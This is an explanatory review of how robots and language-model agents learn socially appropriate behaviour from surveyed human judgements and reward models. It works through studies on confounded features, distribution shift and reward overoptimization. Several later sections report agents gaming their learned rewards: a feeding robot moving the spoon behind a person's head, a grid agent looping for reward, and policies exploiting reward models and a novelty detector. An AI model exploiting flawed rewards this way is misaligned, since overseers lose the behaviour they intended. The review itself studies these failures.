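Collecting more answers from people with the same wrong belief about how the agent will behave would only repeat the mistake. But the amount of data does affect which belief is best. If answers are unlimited and noiseless and the agent can learn any policy, respondents should assume it will behave perfectly, because it can. If answers are few or the agent is less capable, they should judge which action is best given how it will actually behave after training. Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing respondents recordings of the agent's current behaviour and updating them as it trains. The recordings must be representative, because leaving out failures would skew people's answers.

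### One robot and three definitions of success

Even when respondents and researchers understand each other, someone has to decide which judgements to count and how to turn them into numbers. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) compared three such decisions using Sota, a talking robot they placed next to the floor maps in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days. Sota gave directions and chatted. Before each encounter, it chose one of six speaking styles, which combined slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers.

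Each definition of success applied to 480 encounters, of which the researchers analysed 467 for the last one:

- The visitor rated the encounter 6 or 7 out of 7.
- The conversation ended with a farewell or thanks.
- The visitor spoke at least twice, with the robot replying in between.

Visitors gave the ratings on a tablet. For the other two definitions, three of the researchers watched by video and decided by majority vote. The robot learned by Thompson sampling, a method that keeps a range of plausible success rates for each style, draws one value at random from each range, and uses the style with the highest draw. The robot therefore uses successful styles more often but still occasionally tries styles it knows little about.

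The robot trained on ratings mostly spoke at normal speed and gave detailed answers. When it was trained on farewells, it chose concise answers in three quarters of encounters and almost never gave detailed ones at slow or fast speed. When it was trained on the number of turns, it favoured slow, concise speech most and fast, detailed speech second. Song and colleagues conclude that no single style is best and that operators should choose a reward to suit their goal.

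They also ran the robot with styles chosen at random, mostly on holidays, and those results complicate the picture.

| Style | Chosen: ratings | Chosen: farewells | Chosen: turns | Random trial: ratings | Random trial: farewells | Random trial: turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 9% | 20% | 42% | 42% | 27% | 41% |
| Slow, detailed | 8% | 2% | 2% | 40% | 29% | 51% |
| Normal, concise | 20% | 31% | 21% | 63% | 24% | 47% |
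| Normal, detailed | 50% | 22% | 4% | 57% | 43% | 64% |
| Fast, concise | 3% | 24% | 6% | 74% | 50% | 67% |
| Fast, detailed | 9% | 2% | 25% | 72% | 47% | 76% |

*How often the mall robot chose each style under each reward, and how often each style succeeded when a program chose styles at random.*

In the random trial, the two fast styles did best by all three definitions. Slow, concise speech, which the robot trained on turns had favoured, came last when measured by turns. Song and colleagues don't compare the two sets of results directly because holiday visitors differ from weekday visitors. But if a change of visitors can alter the ranking this much, it may also explain some of the differences between the three trained robots.

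Chance probably played a part too. Under the farewell reward, four styles had success rates between 33% and 39%, too close to rank with confidence. Slow, detailed speech and fast, detailed speech each failed in all five initial trials, and the robot then tried them only four and three more times, respectively.

A longer trial that covered weekdays and holidays would reduce both problems, but it would not settle which definition of success to use. A visitor who asks where the toilets are, hears the answer and hurries off has got what he came for. Yet the conversation counts as a failure if success is measured by the number of turns, or by farewells unless he says thank you. The cut-off for ratings has a similar effect. A style that always earns a 5 is counted as never succeeding, while one that earns a 7 from half the visitors and a 1 from the rest is counted as succeeding half the time.

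### The price of a failed handshake

An older experiment shows how much a single reward value can matter. *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2017) describes a Pepper robot that learned to greet people over 14 days in a cafeteria, common rooms and other places. It could wait, look at someone, wave or offer its hand. The reward came from a touch sensor in the hand, so no one rated the robot during training. The reward was 1 for a completed handshake, -0.1 for a failed attempt and 0 for the other actions.

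The researchers then trained five versions with penalties of 0, −0.1, −0.2, −0.5 and −1 for a failed handshake. The robot always tried to shake hands when there was no penalty, but was reluctant to try when the penalty was −1.

A short calculation shows why. If a person accepts with probability $p$ and a failure costs $c$, offering a hand is worth $p - (1-p)c$ on average. Ignoring what happens afterwards, the robot should offer its hand only if

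$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With no penalty, any chance of success is enough for the robot to act. A penalty of 0.1 requires a chance above 9%, a penalty of 0.5 above 33%, and a penalty of 1 above 50%. More days in the cafeteria would help the robot estimate each person's chance of accepting, but the penalty would still determine how high that chance must be.

Qureshi and colleagues chose among the five versions by having three volunteers judge the robots' decisions in recorded scenes not used in training. The version with a penalty of −0.1 matched the volunteers' judgements best. The volunteers therefore helped to pick the penalty after training, but only from five values the researchers had chosen.

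A survey could have helped earlier, but only if it asked the right question. Almost everyone would rank a completed handshake above no attempt, and no attempt above an offered handshake that the person doesn't accept. That ranking is consistent with all four penalties above zero, just as the ranking in the gambling example is consistent with a win of 9 or 11. Researchers would learn more by asking how likely a person should be to accept before the robot offers its hand. If respondents said one in ten, the penalty should be about 0.11.

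## What decides the agent's action in a situation the survey did not cover?

Suppose researchers asked the right question and the reward model reproduces the respondents' answers exactly, but in every case respondents saw, the person on the phone was also behind a closed door. A household robot now arrives with a parcel and finds its owner on the phone with the door open. The survey answers don't settle whether the robot should speak or wait. Its action depends on how it represents situations and on what it learned before the survey, and its developers may not have considered this difference when choosing either.

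### The phone or the door

Eight of ten respondents preferred waiting, so speaking scores ln 4, or 1.39, below waiting in every survey case. Suppose the reward model explains this gap with two features:

$$r(s,\text{wait}) - r(s,\text{speak}) = w_{\text{phone}}\,x_{\text{phone}} + w_{\text{door}}\,x_{\text{door}}$$

Here $x_{\text{phone}}$ is 1 if the person is on the phone and 0 otherwise, and $x_{\text{door}}$ is 1 if the door is closed and 0 if it is open. Both equal 1 in every survey case, so the answers determine only the sum of the two weights, which is ln 4. The model predicts every survey answer equally well whether it puts all of that weight on the phone or all of it on the door.

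With the door open, only the phone's weight affects the gap. If the model put all the weight on the phone, the gap is still ln 4, and the robot speaks 20% of the time (assuming $\beta$ is 1 and the reference policy is uniform). If it put all the weight on the door, the gap is zero and the robot speaks 50% of the time.

Developers often add a penalty on the squared weights. The squares sum to 1.92 if one feature has a weight of ln 4 and the other has zero, but only 0.96 if each has a weight of ln 2, so a weak penalty splits the effect equally. The gap in the new case is then ln 2, and the robot speaks 33% of the time. Ordinary gradient training without a penalty gives the same split if both weights start at zero, because each step changes them by the same amount. No respondent said that phones and doors matter equally, so the equal weighting comes entirely from the fitting procedure.

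The robot's action also depends on the list of features. Suppose the robot records a call with three features (a phone at the ear, a voice, an entry in the calendar) and the door with one. The penalty then gives each feature a quarter of ln 4, so when the door is open the three call features keep three quarters of the gap, and the robot speaks 26% of the time. Stranger weights, such as −1 on the phone and 2.39 on the door, also fit, and with them the robot speaks in 73% of open-door cases.

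A survey case with a call and an open door would separate the effect of the call from that of the closed door, whereas more answers about closed-door calls would not. But the same problem arises for any other pair of features that always occur together. Randomly generated scenes, like those in *Mind Your Manners!*, separate such pairs, but only among the features that the program varies.

| What the reward model learned | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 1$, untrained robot speaks 90% of the time |
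|---|---|---|---|
| The phone matters | 20% | under 0.001% | 69% |
| Both matter equally | 33% | 0.1% | 82% |
| The door matters | 50% | 50% | 90% |

*How often the robot speaks to someone on the phone with the door open. The first two columns assume that the untrained robot speaks half the time.*

The last column shows the effect of earlier training. If the model attributes the preference for waiting entirely to the door, it gives speaking and waiting the same score in the new case, and the penalised solution leaves the reference policy unchanged there. A robot that spoke 90% of the time in that case before training on the survey still does so afterwards, although most respondents preferred waiting in every case they saw.

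### Learning from 25 actions and choosing among 25 others

The best evidence would come from a study that covers the whole process, from the survey to people's judgements of what the trained agent does in unseen situations, but no such study seems to have been published. Several studies resemble parts of this process. Song and colleagues' shopping mall robot learned from live encounters without a survey beforehand. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) describes an agent that learned to interpret people's reactions to its behaviour and then improved its policy with new observers, but on the same task. For *SocialRL* (2026), which trains language models for social dialogue, three annotators checked the automatic judgements that supplied the reward.

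The closest study is probably *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023). The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay a taxi driver and wearing a scary costume to a costume party. Twenty people rated how ethical each action was from 0 to 100, and the average rating became the agent's reward. The agent could choose among only 25 of the actions while it learned. Then the researchers stopped its learning and had it choose among the other 25.

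The agent was simple. At each of 1,000 steps it saw ten actions, predicted a reward for each, picked one and received that action's rating with a little noise. To predict the reward of an action, it used a table of similarities between actions, which the researchers gave it and which it couldn't change. In its basic form, the prediction for a new case is

$$\hat{y}_{\text{new}} = k_*^{\top} K^{-1} y$$

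where $y$ lists the known ratings, $K$ holds the similarities among the rated cases, and $k_*$ holds the similarities between the new case and each rated one.

In the parcel example, two agents trained on the same ratings can disagree about whether speaking is appropriate because their $k_*$ differs. Suppose respondents rated speaking during a call behind a closed door 2 points below neutral, and speaking to someone reading with the door open 2 points above. If these two cases have a similarity of zero to each other, the prediction for a new case is the sum of the known ratings, each weighted by its similarity to the new case. An agent that judges similarity mainly by whether someone is on the phone might give an open-door call a similarity of 0.8 to the closed-door call and 0.2 to the reader, which yields −1.2. An agent that judges mainly by whether the door is open might reverse the two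 similarities, which yields +1.2.

Wynn and colleagues tested this by changing the similarities between actions and keeping the ratings the same. One agent used another 200 people's judgements of how similar the actions were. Another agent treated two actions as similar if their descriptions had about the same number of characters. On the 25 new actions, the agent with human similarities chose actions with an average moral rating of 71 and picked one rated below 50 about 18 times in 1,000. The agent that compared lengths averaged 52 and picked such actions 438 times in 1,000.

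Wynn and colleagues also took similarities from 20 language models, because few developers would build an agent that judges actions by the length of their descriptions. The models' similarities correlated with people's at between 0.06 and 0.40, so even the most human-like model differed considerably from people. Agents with more human-like similarities chose more moral actions among the 25 new ones, with a correlation of 0.63. The correlation rose to 0.77 when the researchers measured human-likeness only on pairs of one old and one new action. This fits their mathematical analysis, in which errors in $k_*$ do more damage than errors in $K$.

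The correlation alone would be weak evidence, because the twenty models differ in many ways besides how human-like they are. But the researchers also moved individual models' similarities step by step towards the human ones, and every model's performance improved. In simulations with artificial ratings, they made the similarities gradually worse. Past a certain point, the agent did worse than one that ignored similarity and learned about each action separately.

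The researchers repeated the experiment with nine other qualities, including fairness, compassion and enjoyability. Learning carried over very unevenly, even with human similarities.

| Quality rated | While learning | On new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 15 | 3 |
| Morality | 38 | 18 |
| Honesty | 35 | 75 |
| Enjoyability | 60 | 398 |
| Compassion | 57 | 410 |

*How many times in 1,000 choices an agent with human similarity judgements picked an action that people had rated below 50.*

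The researchers divided the actions between the two phases at random, so a shortage of compassionate actions can't explain the last row. The agent had learned which of its 25 actions were compassionate but could not tell which of the other 25 were. All 50 came from a collection about justice, so people may have judged their similarity more by fairness than by kindness. If so, a representation that is human-like overall may still be a poor guide to a particular quality. Nobody has checked how well such similarities predict appropriateness.

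Difficulty was an exception, because across the 20 language models, more human-like similarities did not significantly improve agents' predictions of how challenging people would find a new action. Wynn and colleagues suspect that how challenging an action is depends too much on the person. The same may be true of some manners, since respondents agreed little about robots that carry drinks or start conversations.

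People judged the 25 new actions in this study, so it covers more of the process than most studies do. But they judged one-line descriptions without any surrounding situation, and the agent's choices never changed what it could do next. The respondents were all English speakers in the United States. The results show that representation can determine what an agent does with actions nobody rated for it, but they can't show how a robot would behave in a physical setting such as a hallway.

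### Practising without the judges

An agent that learns from a reward model stores what it has learned in both the policy and the reward model. In a new situation, one can be right when the other is wrong. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) compared the two in a small simulated world, where a program called the caregiver replaced human judges.

The agent moved around a five-by-five grid with a few obstacles. The caregiver gave it 0.4 points for reaching a green square, and it lost 0.045 points for each step forward. When the caregiver left, an ordinary agent soon stopped going to the green square, because it kept losing points for walking and no longer got any for arriving. Another agent had used the caregiver's rewards to train a reward model. It kept learning from that model after the caregiver left, and its performance didn't drop.

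To test the agent in new situations, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it with one obstacle for 6,000 episodes, then increased the number of obstacles to five. They froze one copy of the agent and let another practise for 6,000 more episodes using only its own reward model. They scored both copies by the rewards the caregiver would have given. The copy that practised scored significantly higher than the frozen one, and its score was not significantly different from that of an agent that still received the caregiver's rewards.

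They explain this by saying that a policy has to produce a sequence of moves, and four more obstacles can change most of them, while the reward model only has to score one move at a time, and reaching the green square is worth 0.4 however many obstacles there are. Some social situations may be similar. If respondents dislike a robot that blocks a doorway, a good reward model might also give blocking a doorway a low score in a house with a different layout, and the robot could practise other routes in simulation. The open door is a harder case because it may change which action is appropriate. If the reward model scores that case wrongly, practice can't correct the error and may make the robot's behaviour worse.

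Rong and Kleiman-Weiner saw this when they trained the reward model on a twelfth of the data. During practice, the agent collected more and more reward from that model but reached the green square less often, because it had found a loop that the model scored highly.

The same paper contains a version of the phone-and-door problem. In another grid, a boulder blocked a second player's way, and the caregiver rewarded the agent when that player reached its goal. The agent learned to move the boulder and kept helping in new grids after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a real caregiver might more naturally praise the agent for moving the boulder. The agent would then learn that moving boulders is the goal. It would act like the first agent in every grid where a boulder is in the way, but if the path was already clear, it would presumably move the boulder anyway, perhaps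 into the other player's way.

### Manners from a comic strip

If a survey covers too few situations, developers can use judgements from other sources. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) uses *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. In earlier work, some of the same researchers trained a classifier on descriptions of the two boys' behaviour. It was up to 90% accurate on the comic, and 83% and 85% accurate on two other collections of text it had not trained on.

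They then used the classifier to guide agents in three text-based worlds. One was a playground, which is close to the comic. In the others, the agent was a superhero stopping a bank robbery or a post office clerk stamping forms. Each agent also received an ordinary reward for its task. The researchers tried multiplying this reward by the classifier's score for an action. They also tried leaving the reward unchanged and using the score to change the probability of each action.

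In the superhero world, the shortest solution involved beating an informant and shooting a robber, and an agent with only the task reward learned to do that. The agents whose task reward depended on the classifier almost always took the longer, peaceful route. The comic has no bank robberies, so in this case learning carried over to a very different setting.

The agents that did so well as superheroes did worse as post office clerks, hardly ever helping customers. Each time the clerk helped someone, it lost the chance to earn a point for one of the forms, and Al Nahian and colleagues think the classifier's score didn't make up for the lost points. This may be partly because both agents multiplied the task reward by that score, so if helping earns no task reward, the product is zero however polite the action is. The agent whose action probabilities depended on the classifier helped much more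 often, but it earned only about 40% of the highest task score. All these agents used the same classifier, so the clerk's behaviour depended largely on how the researchers had combined the classifier's judgements with the task.

The wording of the actions also mattered. Fifty online workers wrote descriptions of what the agent could do, and the researchers kept three for each action, making three sets. With two of the sets, the superhero agent strongly preferred the peaceful actions. With the third, which described the same actions in the same situation, the classifier labelled some peaceful actions as bad, and the agent took a mix of peaceful and bad actions. A household robot that turns camera images into text before scoring them could have the same weakness, since "enters the study" and "barges into the study" might describe the same movement.

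The researchers themselves decided which actions counted as normative, and no panel of people judged the agents' conduct. In the playground and the post office, they counted nearly every action that wasn't needed for the task as normative. This scoring favors an agent that wanders about.

### What a language model already knows

Wynn and colleagues also gave their task to nine chat models, including GPT-4. Each prompt listed the actions the model had already tried, with their rewards, and ten options for its next choice. While learning, none of the models averaged more than three immoral actions, and most averaged fewer than one. The researchers attribute this to the models' earlier training on human preferences. The models had so little left to learn from the ratings that the experiment could barely distinguish between them.

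Models can also differ in how they tend to act in the same situation. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in economic games. In one, two players choose in turn whether to cooperate or defect. GPT-4o cooperated as first mover 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people in an earlier laboratory experiment. Two of OpenAI's small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated. If developers trained all three models on the same survey about parcels, robots running them might still respond differently to an open door.

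Lu and colleagues then trained GPT-4o further to see whether a new set of preferences would carry over to other situations. They used supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, so their results may not apply to reinforcement learning. The solutions also came from a formula instead of human judgements. Two copies of the model each learned from 400 solutions to the cooperation game. The rational agent's solutions maximised its own payoff, while the moral agent's gave equal weight to its own payoff and to what it would earn if the other player acted as it did.

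The rational agent was meant to maximise its own payoff, but as first mover it always cooperated, even when its own estimate of the other player made that a poor choice. With one set of payoffs, given its stated expectations, cooperating would earn about 28 points and defecting about 50. The researchers suspect that the training set biased the agent. To distinguish selfish play from other motives, they had filled it with games in which a selfish first mover should cooperate, so the rule "cooperate when you go first" fitted most of the examples as well as "maximise your payoff" did.

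Lu and colleagues tested the two agents on a topic further from their training, driverless cars, using dilemmas they describe as part of the Moral Machine experiment. In one, the car can kill either its passenger or ten pedestrians. Both agents always said that sacrificing the passenger was the moral choice, but so did GPT-4o without the extra training. People gave that answer 74% to 79% of the time. The new training alone therefore can't explain the agents' unanimity, and Lu and colleagues concede that they can't separate its effect from that of the model's earlier safety training. The models had often refused to discuss the dilemmas until the prompt included a statement that the study was hypothetical.

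Another dilemma separated the agents more clearly. The researchers asked them to suppose they were travelling with a family member or a coworker, and to say how likely they were to buy a car that saves the most lives, or one that always protects its passengers.

| Car and companion | Rational agent | Moral agent | GPT-4o before training | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves most lives, family member | 20 | 66 | 66 | 27 |
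| Saves most lives, coworker | 87.5 | 67 | 71 | 36.5 |
| Protects passengers, family member | 0 | 7 | 14 | 46 |
| Protects passengers, coworker | 1 | 2 | 21 | 41 |

*Average stated likelihood of buying each car, from 0 to 100, in the study by Lu and colleagues. They read people's figures for the life-saving car off a graph in the original survey.*

Training on an abstract game clearly changed the rational agent's answers about cars. Lu and colleagues interpret its reluctance to buy the life-saving car for a family trip as self-interest. But a self-interested passenger should want the car that protects passengers, and the rational agent gave that car a 0. Its answers about the life-saving car for the family trip also vary as much as they would if it had answered 100 in 40 of its 200 runs and 0 in the other 160. That looks more like switching between two extremes than a settled preference.

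The moral agent's answers hardly depended on who was in the car, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign of a consistent principle. For the life-saving car, though, its answers were within five points of those GPT-4o gave before the extra training. Most of the apparent moral principle could therefore have been in GPT-4o before it was trained on the game.

*Sotopia-RL* (2025) suggests something similar about reinforcement learning. It trained a language model to achieve goals in social conversations, such as reaching an agreement. The researchers worried that this might make the model easier to talk into bad behaviour, so they tested it on ethical questions and on prompts that invite toxic language. Its safety results were largely the same as those of a version trained only to imitate good conversations, although it produced toxic text less often under ordinary instructions. The reward was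 for success in conversation, and the agent mostly kept its earlier behaviour on ethical questions and toxic language.

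## When does learned behaviour break down outside the survey?

Training a language model to succeed in conversation left its answers to ethical questions mostly unchanged. Other agents learned behaviour that was useless or worse, even though their reward models predicted held-out judgements almost perfectly. A household robot could fail similarly for three reasons. Its reward model may rely on a cue that merely accompanied good actions in the survey. It may face situations or have possible actions unlike those people judged. Or training may have pushed its policy towards actions the reward model overrates.

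### A spoon behind the head

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained simulated robots on three tasks: reaching a target with an arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. A program compared recorded attempts using each task's true reward, so the study used no human judgements. They fitted a reward model to 52,326 comparisons per task with the Bradley-Terry formula, then used that model to train a policy.

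| Task | Held-out pairs ordered correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

*Accuracy of the reward models of Tien and colleagues, and how often the trained robots succeeded.*

The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. The feeding robot tended to carry the spoon past the mouth and even behind the person's head.

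In most recorded attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Suppose $x$ is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, in centimetres. The reward should be $-|x|$, but $-x$ gives exactly the same scores as long as the spoon stays in front, so the recordings make the two rewards as hard to tell apart as the phone and the closed door. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, the correct reward is −10 and the other is +10. Under $-x$, the best place for the spoon is therefore as far behind the head as the arm can reach.

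The misbehaving robot had learned its reward well. The feeding reward model gave it an average score of 277, compared with 124 for a robot trained on the true reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion and distinguishes it from goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent pursues the wrong goal, which can happen even when the reward is correct. In its example of goal misgeneralisation, agents trained on a video game where the coin always lay to the right learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. Researchers can tell the two problems apart by having the reward model score the bad behaviour. A high score means the fault is in the reward model.

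The held-out test did not reveal the problem because its attempts came from the same source as the training attempts, an expert policy with some of its actions replaced by random ones. The 52,326 comparisons also covered only 324 attempts, paired in every possible way, so comparing them again would not have added examples of a spoon behind someone's head. New attempts did help the feeding robot, which succeeded 6% of the time with 40 recorded attempts, 44% with 120 and 60% with 324, but the scratching robot never succeeded more than 1.3% of the time.

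Scratching may have been hardest because its reward combines several conditions. The tool has to touch the itch, move a certain distance from its last point of contact and not press too hard. The reward model had all of this information but did not learn to combine it. When Tien and colleagues added one input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched, performance rose sharply. Whether something counts as "interrupting" probably also depends on a combination of who is speaking, to whom, and whether they have paused.

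The method worked better with a simpler reward. It learned a roughly correct reward model from 7,140 comparisons for a simulated running animal whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

The robot did worse when the reward model lacked relevant information. When the feeding reward model could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. A robot with the same limited view but the true reward succeeded 99% of the time. The missing information was therefore needed to learn what the judge valued, but not to do the task. A reward model for manners with no input for telephones would have the same problem, even if the robot could handle a call well.

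Inconsistent answers also harmed training in a way that held-out accuracy did not show. In one version, the simulated judge sometimes picked the worse attempt when two were close, which mislabelled about 3% of the comparisons. Held-out accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the trained robots did far worse. The reward model with the best held-out accuracy may therefore not be the best one for training. Survey respondents are much less consistent than this simulated judge.

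### Unfamiliar requests and unfamiliar replies

A reward model can also fail on material simply because the material is new, even if nobody has optimised it against the model. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) translated replies into French, Spanish and German, and accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.69%. A survey of the field, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), cites these figures but wrongly attributes the drop to random word changes, which were a separate experiment.

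LeVine and colleagues tested one fairly small reward model on pairs of summaries that people had compared. Translating only the source texts lowered accuracy to 70.29%, and translating both the texts and the summaries lowered it to 64.44%. Since guessing gives 50%, the drop to 65.69% removes about 30% of the model's advantage over chance. Some of the loss may come from the translation software, because a clumsy translation can make the better summary read worse than the other.

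For manners, the small effect of changing the source texts is more worrying than the larger effect of changing the summaries. In the word-change experiment, accuracy fell less than the researchers expected, even when they turned the source texts into random words. The reward model apparently scored the summaries largely without using the source texts. This may do little harm with summaries, since fluent summaries are often good, but it matters more for manners because nobody can judge whether speaking is appropriate without knowing about the call.

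A fall in accuracy would be less dangerous if the reward model's confidence fell with it, because the robot could then ask for help. LeVine and colleagues found that confidence fell with accuracy only when the replies were very strange. When they changed a few words, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was most overconfident about slightly unfamiliar replies. A silent video call is also slightly unfamiliar, because it looks almost like the calls in the survey.

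They also tried to detect unfamiliar material from the overall level of the scores. Given a translated pair of summaries and an original pair, this method would pick out the translated pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It may have done poorly partly because comparisons within a situation don't determine the overall level of reward, which the method relies on.

Liu and colleagues report two more drops in performance, both found by other researchers. A reward model trained to check steps in mathematics carried over to physics and chemistry but did much worse in psychology and history. Scores derived from a DPO policy lost up to 7% in accuracy on replies written by a different language model, a larger drop than for ordinary reward models. This need not conflict with the earlier result in which a DPO model summarised news articles better than a model trained with a reward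 model. That test measured how well the models wrote, and a model can write good summaries without reliably judging those written by others.

### One question, four fitting answers

Differences in language and subject matter are crude. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) comes closer to appropriateness by testing whether reward models can identify what kind of answer a request calls for. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four replies that differed in style, such as how formal, detailed or technical they were, and then four versions of the request, each meant to suit a different reply. In one task about armed robbery, a terse, formal reply suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one suits a request for help explaining the term to teenagers at a safety workshop.

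Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The best one scored the fitting reply higher in 70% of pairs. No model ranked the fitting reply first of the four more than 49% of the time (guessing would give 25%). They also reworded each request twice without changing its meaning. The model that did best on pairs ranked the four replies in the same order for all three wordings only 58% of the time. A robot that relied on such a model might wait if its owner is "on a call with a client" but speak if she is "talking to a client on the phone".

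Language models wrote all the benchmark's requests and replies, and the correct reply to each request is the one the request was written for. Other language models checked the material, and the researchers inspected a fifth of it by hand, but no panel of ordinary users judged which replies were fitting. The benchmark also has no familiar cases for comparison, so it shows that reward models often miss what a request calls for, but not whether they do so because the requests are new to them.

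The fall from 70% with two replies to 49% with four matters because a policy in training effectively chooses among far more than four replies. With more replies, it is more likely that an unsuitable one gets a higher score than it deserves.

### When training finds the errors

Suppose every score equals the true reward plus a random error, and that the reward and the error have equal variance. An action that scores 2 points above the mean is then, on average, only 1 point better than the mean, because actions with high scores tend to have positive errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that when rewards and errors are normally distributed, the expected gain in true reward, as a fraction of the gain in score, equals the true reward's share of the total variance. In this model, further training raises the true reward by less than it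 raises the score, but it never does harm, because actions with higher scores are still better on average.

Their experiments turned out worse than that. Having people judge everything would have been too expensive, so the researchers instead used a reward model with six billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on most of those pairs. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

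They optimised in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ replies and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Both ways, the gold score first rose and then fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(u - v\,d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(u - v \log d)$$

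Here $u$ reflects how fast the score rises at first and $v$ how strongly it later falls, and both depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = u/2v$ and returns to zero at $d = u/v$, so going twice as far as the best point wipes out the entire gain. With reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the best distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 replies per prompt, then tested its prediction with up to 60,000, so the evidence for it goes beyond a fit to existing data.

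Methods that train without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Reply length was one of the cues the models exploited, but correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

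### A small average error and a large regret

The score can fall in this way even when the reward model is almost always right. Suppose the robot with the parcel has a third action, taking the phone out of its owner's hand. The true rewards are 1.39 for waiting, 0 for speaking and −10 for taking the phone. The reward model gives the correct rewards for the first two but +2 for taking the phone. If only one in a thousand judged examples shows that action, the average error is 12/1000, or 0.012, and a test on 1,000 held-out examples has a 37% chance of not including it. But a robot that maximises the learned reward takes the phone every time, and its regret, the shortfall from the best action, is 11.39.

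To see when a small error does guarantee a small regret, let $D(a)$ be the share of judged examples that show action $a$, and let $\varepsilon = \sum_a D(a)\,|\hat r(a) - r(a)|$ be the average error of the learned reward $\hat r$. If $a^*$ is the best action and $\hat a$ the one with the highest learned reward, then

$$r(a^*) - r(\hat a) \;\le\; |r(a^*) - \hat r(a^*)| + |\hat r(\hat a) - r(\hat a)| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\min\{D(a^*),\, D(\hat a)\}}$$

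The first step holds because $\hat a$ has at least as high a learned reward as $a^*$. The second holds because the two errors, weighted by their shares, add up to at most $\varepsilon$. In the example the limit is 0.012/0.001, or 12, just above the actual regret. If each of the three actions had made up a third of the examples, the regret could have been at most 0.036 with the same average error.

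A low error is therefore less reassuring when the actions are rare in the data. The argument assumes a single situation and a single choice, and it measures error in the rewards themselves. Researchers usually know only how many held-out pairs the model orders correctly, which is less informative. The limit is also a worst case, since the errors might fall on harmless actions. But rare actions have the fewest judgements to correct their errors, and maximising the learned reward favours those whose rewards the model overestimates.

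*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail, while one trained on a deliberately pessimistic estimate succeeds if the data cover enough of the relevant actions.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

The KL penalty from the second section should help here because it discourages actions that the reference policy rarely takes. Suppose the untrained robot takes each action as often as it appears in the judged examples, so it takes the phone once in a thousand times and otherwise waits or speaks equally often.

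| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Takes the phone | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 0.2 | 4.1% | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 48% | 1.68 | −4.09 |
| No penalty | 100% | 2.00 | −10.00 |

*The robot's behaviour in the example as the penalty gets weaker.*

The true reward rises and then falls, much as the gold score did, while the learned reward only rises. A penalty weight of 0.5 works well, but 0.1, a common default, fails badly. Someone who saw only the learned reward would have no reason to stop at 0.5 rather than lower the weight to 0.1.

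The penalty has a mixed record. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy from moving too far from the original, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Tien and colleagues tried a different penalty, based on a network trained to tell familiar states from new ones. Their robot learned to exploit that network too, and its performance got worse.

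Developers still need to know how far the policy can safely move, and Aouad and colleagues tie this to the amount of data. For a policy with a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the original, trained on $M$ comparisons, they prove that

$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\le\; \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward across replies and $p$ is the share of replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original policy can't raise this ceiling and risks over-optimisation. The ceiling also rises very slowly with more data. If every judged reply is relevant, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations and a million allow 5.4. If only one in a hundred is relevant, 1,000 comparisons allow 2.5.

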